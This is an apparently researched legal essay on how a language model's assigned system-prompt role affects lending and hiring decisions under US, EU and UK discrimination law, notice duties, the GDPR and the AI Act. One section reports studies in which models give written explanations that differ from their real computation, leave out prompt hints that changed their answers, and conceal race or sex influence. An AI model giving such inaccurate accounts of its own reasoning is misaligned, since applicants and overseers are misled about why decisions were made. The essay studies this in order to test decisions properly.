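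**Justification.** Limiting defaults is a legitimate aim, but the bank needs evidence that the role achieves it. Suppose the bank earns $1,000 on every loan that is repaid and loses $9,000 on every default, so it breaks even when 10 per cent of borrowers default. In the cautious role, the system rejects 255 people it would accept in the helpful role. If 6 per cent of them would have defaulted, the bank has given up about $102,000 in profit, and the justification fails. If 15 per cent would have defaulted, the bank has avoided a loss of about $127,500, and the justification is much stronger.

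The bank cannot observe how rejected applicants would have repaid their loans. It could estimate this by lending to a random sample of applicants it would otherwise reject, or by checking how rejected applicants repaid similar loans from other lenders. The word "cautious" and a plausible written explanation from the model provide neither kind of evidence.

**Less discriminatory alternatives.** The helpful role narrows the gap, but it also approves 780 people instead of 525, so the bank can fairly object that it is a different lending policy. A better comparison would keep the number of approvals the same. If the model scores each file, the bank can use the helpful role and raise the pass mark until only 525 people pass. Suppose 275 of them come from group A and 250 from group B, a ratio of 0.91. If these borrowers default no more often than the 525 selected by the cautious role, the bank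 can meet its business need with a much smaller gap. If they default slightly more often, no fixed rule determines how many extra defaults a given reduction in disparity justifies, and courts have not agreed on how much more an alternative may cost the bank.

A debiasing instruction changes the lending, even though it looks like the simplest alternative because it adds only one sentence and leaves the role in place. The no-bias sentence that Bowen and colleagues tested also lowered white applicants' interest rates, so a lender that adopted it would earn less on each loan. The lender would have to measure defaults and income again, as after any other policy change.

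Language models make alternatives easy to find. Tripathy and Buckmann had a second model rewrite the prompt many times to find a larger racial gap, and an applicant's expert could use the same method to find a smaller one. With thousands of possible prompts, a bank would find it hard to argue that no better prompt existed. But a search that large will also turn up prompts that look fair only by luck, so both sides would need to test the best ones on applications not used in the search.

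Choosing a role for its effect on racial gaps carries its own legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it fairly for everyone. A bank that compares roles on old files before launch and then uses one role for all applicants therefore faces less legal risk than a bank that changes the role after seeing which applicants were rejected that month.

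### The 2026 change to Regulation B

On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule ending disparate-impact liability under Regulation B, effective 21 July. The regulation had recognised an "effects test" since 1977, but it now provides that ECOA contains no such test. The change follows Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, in which President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes a government-wide effort covering guidance, regulation and enforcement. An executive order directs federal agencies, but it cannot repeal a statute or stop a private person from suing under one.

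The CFPB argues mainly from the statute's wording. Employment law forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Supreme Court relied on those phrases when it allowed disparate-impact claims under both laws. ECOA has no similar phrase. It makes it unlawful to discriminate against an applicant on the basis of race, sex and other listed characteristics. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied on congressional committee reports, including a 1976 Senate report in which the committee cited *Griggs* and invited courts to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB replies that such reports cannot supply words missing from the statute.

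Critics also find support in the text. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in the first lawsuit against the rule, points out that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs* itself, three years before Congress put them into ECOA. It adds that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have confined ECOA to intentional discrimination. The first argument is not very strong because, as the CFPB notes, *Griggs* uses "because of" and "on the basis of" without apparent distinction. The second is little better, since Congress can reject a bill for many reasons.

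Section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, is a harder problem for the CFPB. It forbids lenders to "discriminate against any person" because of race and other traits but doesn't mention effects, so it closely resembles ECOA. Yet the Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that it allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB answers that section 805 also exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race. That exemption would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful, and ECOA has nothing like it. But the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after it enacted the section, so for years the housing provision had about as little text supporting disparate-impact claims as ECOA has now.

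Lower courts offer limited guidance on whether ECOA allows disparate-impact liability. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, with little analysis of the text, and two more have assumed so without deciding.

Many of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal came from opponents, some of whom argued that disparate impact matters most for automated credit models, where intent is especially hard to establish. The CFPB answered that intentional proxies remain unlawful and that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and discourage models that expand access to credit. It is also concerned that lenders will adjust their policies with race in mind, which it regards as constitutionally suspect. The opponents seem to be right about the consequence for assigned roles, since a test of intent will miss a product manager who types "cautious" without thinking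 about race. The CFPB accepts that some neutral policies with unequal effects will now escape liability under ECOA, and attributes this to Congress's choice.

The CFPB gave little guidance to lenders that want to keep testing. They do not record race for most non-mortgage loans, so they estimate it from names and addresses when they check their results. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that this was still acceptable, but it declined because it considered the subject too detailed for a regulation.

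Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. They argue that the rule contradicts ECOA, that the CFPB gave no adequate reasons for it, that the 32-day comment period over Thanksgiving was too short, and that the agency's acting director lacks lawful authority. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis and report losing work because lenders want less of it. This suggests that fewer lenders are running the tests that would reveal whether an AI system's assigned role affects some groups more than others.

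The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, the judge has set 12 January 2027 as the deadline for the last written argument. The blog expects the losing side to appeal and says the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League (a civil rights organisation) and an association of community development groups filed the second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October. Rouzer wrote it for the National Consumer Law Center, which helps to represent the plaintiffs. Neither court had ruled on the rule's validity by early December 2026.

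A rejected applicant can still argue that ECOA covers disparate impact, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that courts must interpret statutes for themselves and need not defer to an agency. But ECOA protects a lender that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Our bank might therefore escape liability for refusals under the cautious role after July 2026.

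### Mortgages, jobs and state law

Much of American disparate-impact law survives, so the same role can be open to challenge for one product and not for another:

| Decision | Federal disparate-impact claim in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Personal or car loan | Excluded by Regulation B; courts have yet to rule on the change |
| Mortgage | Available under the Fair Housing Act |
| Hiring, by race or sex | Available under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act |
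| Hiring, by age | Narrower; some appeals courts exclude outside job applicants |

LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) stresses that the new rule does not change the Fair Housing Act. If our bank uses the cautious role for both mortgages and personal loans, its mortgage applicants can still challenge the effects under that Act. A ratio of 0.75 will not be enough, because in *Inclusive Communities* the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity and warned courts not to infer liability from statistics alone. If the applicants could get access to the system, they could show causation directly by rerunning the files under another role.

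For hiring, Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991. An employer must show that a practice with an unequal effect is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If an employer tells a model to rank candidates in the role of "a demanding recruiter" and the rankings have an unequal effect, the employer would have to show how the demanding attitude relates to job performance. Federal agencies may choose not to bring such cases, but rejected candidates can still sue.

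Lenders must also follow state law. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states that keep strict anti-discrimination rules for lenders. Massachusetts had already applied its approach to an algorithm. In July 2025, the state's Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, and that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants in approvals and loan terms. The state also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had automatically refused applicants with certain immigration statuses. Earnest settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to set up a system for testing and overseeing its models.

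A college's default rate and an assigned role are both neutral on their face, and both seem sensible for a lender that worries about losses. The role may be harder to defend, because Earnest could at least point to a number with some connection to repayment, while a bank that has never tested the word "cautious" does not know how the word affects the model's decisions. However, the Earnest case ended in a settlement, which sets no precedent, and it came before the CFPB changed its rule. A state that brought a similar case today would be safer relying on its own statutes than on ECOA.

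### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law has not retreated in the same way. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral "provision, criterion or practice" puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. The directive covers services available to the public, including loans, and a 2004 directive does the same for sex. EU law prohibits discrimination by age, religion, disability and sexual orientation in employment but has no general equivalent for credit, although many member states go further. EU law has no four-fifths threshold. A court would consider how many people were involved and the size of the gap, then ask whether the bank needed the cautious role.

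Direct discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate treatment, does not require hostility or a conscious plan. In 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal considered a case in which a lender had refused a man credit for an online purchase. The lender's automated system scored applicants by sex, first language, age and place of residence, and he would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal found direct discrimination, even though the lender was only trying to predict repayment, and banned the practice under threat of a €100,000 fine. But that system used protected traits as explicit inputs, so the decision does not settle what happens when a language model infers them from a name.

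In British law, direct discrimination does not require a bad motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free, and that age was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that this was direct sex discrimination despite the council's kind intentions, because the man would have swum free if he had been a woman. The same reasoning favours an applicant to our bank whose name alone changed the answer. The bank could reply that the pension age was openly tied to sex, and that where the link is less obvious, British courts examine the decision-maker's conscious or unconscious reasons. The courts would then have to decide how to apply that test to a model.

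Claimants alleging indirect discrimination in the UK do not have to explain why a rule disadvantages their group. *Essop v Home Office* (2017) concerned a test that civil servants had to pass before promotion. Older candidates and those from ethnic minorities passed less often, and nobody could explain why. The Supreme Court held that a proven link between the test and the disadvantage was enough. Group B's applicants would therefore not have to work out why the word "cautious" hurts them, which might be impossible even for the model's developer. The bank would then have to show that the role was a proportionate way of limiting defaults. This would be very difficult if the helpful role with a higher pass mark produced the same default rate and a smaller gap.

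## What reasons must a rejected applicant be given?

An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal first needs to know the reasons for it, but lenders do not send her the system prompt. In the United States, the lender must send her a few short reasons or tell her how to get them. In the European Union, she can ask how the software reached its result. Under both sets of rules, what she must be told depends largely on whether the system's assigned role counts as a reason for the refusal or as part of the lender's private method of assessing applicants.

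### The American notice

Under Regulation B, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The duty also covers existing customers, so if our bank reviewed its credit cards under the cautious role and cut some customers' limits, it would owe them reasons too.

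The CFPB rule *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the lender to state the "principal reason(s)" for the rejection. Citing the lender's "internal standards or policies", or saying that the applicant missed the pass mark on its scoring system, is not enough.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the applicant moved in too recently. The commentary sets no number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help.

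Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the rejection, even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to repayment. If the lender uses a judgmental system, the reasons must come from the factors in the applicant's record that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. If our bank's model counts as judgmental, there may be no person who made the decision.

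Many lenders will probably combine a language model with a conventional credit score. If an applicant meets the score requirement but the model rejects her in its cautious role, the lender must give reasons that come from the model's assessment. If the lender adds a fixed rule to the prompt, such as refusing anyone with a past bankruptcy, it must disclose that specific factor to anyone it rejects because of it.

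A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a lender relies on a report from a credit bureau. The lender must identify the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and usually up to four key factors that lowered it. Those factors explain the bureau's score, not the lender's decision, so disclosing them does not satisfy Regulation B. For example, an applicant's score might be low mainly because she missed a payment, while the lender's model rejected her application because of her debts.

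Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that the FCRA requires notices for some insurance and employment decisions as well as for lending. But it applies to employers only if they used a consumer report, such as a background check. If a model assigned the role of "a demanding recruiter" rejects a candidate after reading only her résumé, she has no right to reasons under either the ECOA or the FCRA.

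### Two withdrawn circulars

The CFPB has twice addressed lenders whose models are hard to explain. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that a lender still had to give specific reasons when its algorithm was too complex for it to identify them. A lender could not use a model that prevented it from giving accurate reasons.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says that a lender may not choose the closest reason on the agency's sample forms if its real reason is not listed. The main example is an algorithm that rejects an applicant because of her profession. A notice citing "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender treated her profession as a predictor of future income. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), a federal appeals court had already criticised the stock phrase "credit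 references are insufficient" because it did not tell a car buyer what was wrong with his references.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty to give reasons remains in force because it comes from ECOA and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. The 2026 rule on disparate impact also left the notice duty in place.

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents at once without criticising the reasoning in any of them. The agency said it wanted to review them and avoid burdening businesses in the meantime. NCLC therefore advises consumers' lawyers to keep using the circulars' arguments. NCLC writes for the consumer side in these disputes, and a court may give a withdrawn document less weight than NCLC hopes. But its main argument depends little on the circulars,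 because Regulation B makes no exception for complicated models.

The practical change is in enforcement. The CFPB said it would not prioritize enforcing the withdrawn guidance and would leave more enforcement to others. State attorneys general and applicants can still bring cases.

### One refusal, two roles

Suppose one of the 255 applicants whom our bank refuses under the cautious role, but would approve under the helpful one, asks for a loan of $12,000. She is self-employed and earns $4,000 a month before tax. Her debt payments are $1,720 a month, or 43 per cent of her income, and she missed one credit-card payment last year. The model recommends refusal and writes that her existing debt is high for her income. The bank sends a notice with the usual legal statements and one reason:

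> We are unable to approve your application for a personal loan of $12,000. Principal reason: excessive obligations in relation to income.

That wording comes from the CFPB's sample form and sounds reasonable for someone with her debts. But the bank copied the reason from the model's explanation, and the model may have rejected her for something else.

A language model generates an explanation the way it generates any other text, by predicting what comes next. Lenders cite debt so often that "existing debt is high" would be a plausible continuation after almost any refusal. Prediction doesn't guarantee that the stated reason matches the computation behind the decision.

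A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one.

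Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to the bank's in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. An assigned role is also text that can change an answer, so a model might leave it out of its reasons too. However, the experiment did not test roles, and both models date from early 2025.

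An explanation can also hide discrimination. In the hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks, the models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or sex had played a part. A bank that checked for bias by reading its model's reasons could miss it.

### Changing one fact at a time

A better way to check the notice is to change one fact in the file and run it again. The result is a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the decision would have differed if that fact had been different. If *x* is the original file, *x*′ is the file with one fact changed, *r* is the role and *c* is the rest of the configuration, the effect of that fact is

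$$P(\text{approve} \mid x', r, c) - P(\text{approve} \mid x, r, c)$$

This is the mirror image of the role effect. Suppose the bank runs each version of our applicant's file 100 times and counts the approvals:

| Version of the file | Cautious role | Helpful role |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 6 | 90 |
| Debt payments of $1,200 instead of $1,720 | 88 | 96 |
| No missed payment | 15 | 93 |
| Salaried instead of self-employed, same income | 11 | 92 |

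Under the cautious role, lower debt payments raise approvals by 82 percentage points, while the other two changes add 9 and 5. "Excessive obligations in relation to income" is therefore an accurate reason. But if the figures for debt and self-employment had been swapped, the same notice would have been wrong. The applicant might have spent a year paying off debts, only for the model to refuse her again for being self-employed. The bank would have had to give self-employment as the reason, which is very close to the CFPB's example of the applicant's profession.

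The test can miss two facts that matter only in combination, because changing either one alone has no effect. An edited file can also become inconsistent, for example if the bank lowers the debt payments but not the balances on the attached statements. And the results hold only for the role and model version that the bank tested. Unlike the model's own explanation, though, they are evidence about what changed the decision.

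Running the file again is more reliable than asking the model what would have changed its decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked models to alter a case just enough to reverse their own prediction. The models typically made changes too small to reverse it. When they weren't required to find the smallest change, they usually reversed the prediction but changed far more than they needed to. If our bank relied on its model's answer and told the applicant that debt payments of $1,650 would have been low enough, she could reach that figure and still be refused.

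### Must the notice mention the role?

The same applicant, with the same debts, would have had a 90 per cent chance of approval under the helpful role. She could argue that her debts therefore cannot be the whole reason for the refusal, and that the notice leaves out the effect of the role. Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons, and the CFPB says one purpose of these notices is to help people improve their credit or correct mistakes. If she knew about the role, she might apply to another lender instead of spending a year reducing her debts. Another purpose is to expose discrimination, and an applicant who has never heard of the role is unlikely to ask whether it affects some groups more than others.

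The bank can reply that a notice is about the applicant. For judgmental systems, the commentary refers to factors in her record, which doesn't include the model's assigned role. The role explains why the model gave her debts so much weight, but the commentary allows lenders to omit that kind of explanation. A notice that cited only the role would probably break the rule, because it would amount to giving the bank's internal standards as the reason for the rejection. Human loan officers also differ in temperament, and lenders don't tell applicants when a strict officer reviewed their file.

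The bank seems to have the better argument if the system has the same role for every applicant. Every refusal depends on both the applicant's circumstances and the lender's standard. Someone whose debt payments take 43 per cent of her income would fail a 40 per cent limit but pass a 45 per cent one, yet the lender gives her debts as the reason and does not have to disclose the limit. A role is harder to check than a numerical limit, which is a reason to test it before use, but mentioning it in the notice would do little to help.

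The answer changes if the bank chooses the role according to something about the applicant. Suppose its software assigns the cautious role to applicants from certain postcodes. Our applicant's address then determined which role the system took when it assessed her and, in all likelihood, whether she got the loan. Her address is in her record, so it would be a factor that the bank "actually considered", and probably a principal reason. A notice that cited only her debts would be incomplete, even though they also mattered. The same applies if a loan officer switches an applicant to the cautious role because he finds her story unconvincing. His doubts are then part of the reason for the refusal, and the bank has to say so specifically and accurately.

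### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives applicants rights against a "controller", the business that decides why and how to use their personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When a business relies on contract or consent, it must let the person give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The regulation's preamble gives automatic refusals of online credit applications and online recruitment without human involvement as examples, so job candidates have these rights too.

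Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, as well as the decision's significance and expected consequences. Unlike an American lender, the controller does not have to send this explanation with every refusal, but it must tell people in advance that it makes automated decisions and give them similar information.

Our bank might say that its decisions are not solely automated, because an employee can step in. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this defence harder in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023). A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. SCHUFA said it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, she might have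 had no right to an explanation from either company, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The same reasoning could cover a vendor that sells recommendations to our bank, if the bank's employees almost always follow them. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that *SCHUFA* left open how much the explanation had to contain.

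The CJEU took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain personal details "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An expert in the Austrian proceedings thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value she had been given for each factor, and a list of other people's scores for comparison.

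The Court recognised a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. However complex the system, the explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The Court added that the Austrian judges could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. In our example, the bank could say that debt payments of $1,200 would probably have led to approval. This is more useful to the applicant than the American notice, which can simply cite her debts.

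It is less clear whether the explanation must mention the assigned role. The bank could point out that the Court wanted people to understand which of their personal data a business had used, and that the words "You are a cautious risk manager" are not personal data. The counterfactual explanation that the Court suggested does not involve the role either. The applicant could answer that an instruction to judge every file cautiously is a principle that the bank "actually applied" to her data. The Court also read "logic" broadly, as covering the use of both personal data and other data to obtain a result.

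The applicant's argument is stronger under the GDPR than under Regulation B, because the GDPR has no equivalent of the rule that lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted. A sentence saying that the system assesses applications from the standpoint of a cautious lender would be short and easy to understand, but it would not be enough alone because it would not explain how her own data affected the result.

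The bank might claim that its prompt is a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A business that relies on secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. A judge might read the whole prompt and order the bank to disclose only the line about the role.

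### Proposals to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that a business could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would help our bank rely on the contract exception, but applicants would keep their right to human intervention. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the GDPR amendments were still under negotiation after the separate changes to the AI Act became law in July 2026.

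The United Kingdom has already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces the general restriction on automated decisions with broader permission, except where the decisions rely on especially sensitive data such as health records. Businesses must still tell people about significant decisions, let them object, and let them ask for human intervention.

### Does Article 86 of the AI Act apply yet?

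The AI Act has its own right to an explanation in Article 86, which covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk AI system's output. The high-risk list in Annex III includes most systems that assess creditworthiness or screen job candidates. If a decision significantly affects someone in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer to explain the main elements of the decision and "the role of the AI system" in it. Here "role" means the part that the system played in the decision, not the role assigned in its prompt.

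Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it would help an applicant whose loan officer read the model's recommendation and then made his own decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so applicants would mostly use the GDPR for fully automated decisions.

Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, still gives this as the Act's general starting date. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones only certain parts, including the first three sections of Chapter III, which now apply to the systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the amendments did not postpone it.

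But Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is one of the postponed provisions. A bank can argue that no credit system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant can answer that Annex III already lists credit systems and that the legislature chose not to postpone her right. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, gives her some support because it justifies the delay by the lack of technical standards and national authorities, and a bank can explain a refusal without either.

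The bank's reading fits the wording better, because Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems and the rule that makes a system high-risk does not yet apply. Applicants who want an explanation before December 2027 would therefore be safer relying on the GDPR. But if an employee made a genuine decision of their own, the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions may not apply, and the applicant would need Article 86.

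## What does the EU AI Act require of whoever sets the role?

The EU AI Act reserves most of its duties for high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The same language model can therefore be part of both a high-risk system and a barely regulated one, depending mainly on its assigned role. A general chatbot told "You are a travel writer" stays outside the high-risk rules. If a bank tells it "You are a credit assessor" and sends it loan applications, that use is on the Act's high-risk list, and the bank may become the system's provider. The bank would then have to test the system, document it and answer to regulators for it. These duties start on 2 December 2027, but the design choices a bank makes now help determine which of them it will have.

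### Intended purpose

Article 3(12) of the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under Article 6(2), the system is high-risk if that purpose appears in Annex III. The definition does not mention system prompts, but a prompt is good evidence of purpose. A business that writes "You are a credit assessor" in its system prompt will struggle to convince a regulator that the system is for something else.

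General chatbots are harder to classify because their makers advertise them for almost everything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat such a chatbot as high-risk unless its maker consistently excludes high-risk uses. Banning credit scoring in the terms of service would not be enough if the maker's examples promoted that use. The guidelines do not bind courts. The Commission took comments on them until 23 July 2026 and does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

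Human approval of the output does not change the system's purpose. Even if a loan officer at our bank signed every refusal, the credit assessor would still be on the list.

### Credit, jobs and insurance

Annex III covers systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness, for recruiting and managing workers, and for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Applied to assigned roles, the European Commission's draft gives roughly these results:

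| Assigned role | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Credit assessor for consumer loans or mortgages | Yes |
| Assistant who helps applicants complete the loan form | No |
| Analyst who assesses companies' creditworthiness | No |
| Recruiter who ranks job applicants | Yes |
| Career coach who helps a candidate improve a CV | No |
| Life or health insurance underwriter | Yes |
| Health insurance claims handler | No |
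| Car insurance underwriter | No |

The job title is only shorthand for what the system does. The form assistant may tell an applicant how an answer could affect her chances, as long as the bank does not use its output to assess her. If loan officers start reading the assistant's notes on applicants, it becomes part of the assessment, whatever its prompt calls it. Annex III exempts credit systems used to detect fraud, but the Commission would require fraud detection to be the main purpose, so calling a credit assessor a "fraud investigator" would not exempt it. Annex III has no fraud exemption for life and health insurance systems.

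The experiments by Asaad and colleagues concerned reports by large companies, so the credit category would not cover a system like theirs. It does cover the self-employed applicant from the previous section, because she wants a personal loan and the bank is assessing her own finances.

The Commission reads this part of Annex III as excluding premium credit cards and holiday loans, on the grounds that it is about access to essential services. But the entry covers evaluating the creditworthiness of "natural persons", with an exception only for fraud, so a court could find that holiday loans count too. The exclusion wouldn't help our bank if it used one system for all its consumer loans, since a single high-risk purpose is enough to make the system high-risk.

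### The exception for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already completed, detects patterns in past human decisions, or prepares for an assessment. Providers decide whether a system qualifies, but they must write down their reasoning and, according to the draft guidelines, register the system in an EU database. The law firm Osborne Clarke's note *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exception may be narrower than many providers expect.

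The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their economic situation or performance at work. A system assigned to assess credit or rank job candidates does this.

It is less clear whether a system that only summarises is exempt. The European Commission gives the example of an exempt system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits and must check the relevant information herself. Suppose our bank uses its model only to summarise loan files for its staff. As a neutral assistant, the model lists the applicant's income, her debts and one missed payment. As a cautious risk manager, it labels the missed payment a warning sign and leaves out her recent pay rise. The second summary evaluates the applicant, and the Commission would not exempt a system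 that evaluates the case or sorts information by how useful it is. The bank could therefore lose the exception by adding a role, even if its documents still described the task as summarising.

Splitting the work between several models does not avoid the problem. If the summary feeds a conventional credit score and the two models together materially influence the decision, the Commission would assess them as one system.

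### Who becomes the provider?

When our bank buys a finished credit product, the vendor is normally the provider and the bank the deployer. Article 25(1) makes a deployer, or anyone else, the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market or in use;
- makes a "substantial modification" to such a system, which remains high-risk; or
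- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Even a one-line change to a prompt could qualify.

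Applied to four things our bank might do, the tests give these results:

| What the bank does | Own name | Substantial modification | New purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses a role supplied with the credit product | No | No, if the vendor assessed that role | No |
| Rewrites the role's tone | Only if it rebrands the product | Only if the change affects compliance | No |
| Adds a sales goal | Only if it rebrands the product | Probably | Not needed, as the product is already high-risk |
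| Gives a general chatbot a lending role | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, if the chatbot was not already high-risk |

If the vendor supplies "cautious" and "balanced" roles and has assessed both, switching between them is a planned change, so the bank remains a deployer even though the switch may alter hundreds of decisions. If the product also includes a debt-collection role that the vendor never assessed for lending, the bank cannot assume that it may use that role for loan applications just because it is in the menu.

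The effect of adding an instruction such as "Explain your decisions warmly" depends on where the bank puts it. It might change the decisions if it goes in the assessor's own prompt, because the model produces its judgment and its prose from the same text, but it cannot change them if it goes in the prompt of a separate model that only writes letters. The bank should run a set of old files under both the original and the new wording. If approvals and error rates hardly change, the edit is probably not a substantial modification. If approvals rise by a tenth, the accuracy figures in the vendor's instructions no longer describe the system the bank is using, and the bank will find it hard to argue that compliance is unaffected.

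Adding a sales goal such as "Help the bank grow its loan book" gives the assessor a reason to approve people that has nothing to do with whether they can repay. Unless the vendor planned for such goals, this is probably a substantial modification, because it changes both the system's risks and its accuracy. The bank could reply that the system still assesses creditworthiness and that human loan officers have sales targets too. That is a reasonable argument that the purpose is the same, but the system's accuracy has still changed. The goal also fits badly with the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026 and which requires lenders to assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest.

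The clearest case is a bank that gives a general chatbot a lending role, because Article 25 explicitly mentions general-purpose systems. If the chatbot's maker has effectively excluded lending, the bank changes the purpose and becomes the provider. The bank also becomes the provider if it buys access to a model and builds the loan software itself, because it has then developed a system and put it into service under its own name. A single employee who pastes one loan application into a chatbot is a harder case. The bank could call this misuse of someone else's product, but that argument gets weaker once the prompt is saved, shared and used every day.

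If the maker promotes its chatbot for lending, then under the draft guidelines the system was already high-risk before the bank used it. The maker would therefore be the provider and the bank only a deployer. If the maker instead clearly rules out high-risk uses, Article 25(2) does not require it to hand over its documentation to a bank that ignores the restriction. The bank would then have all the provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them.

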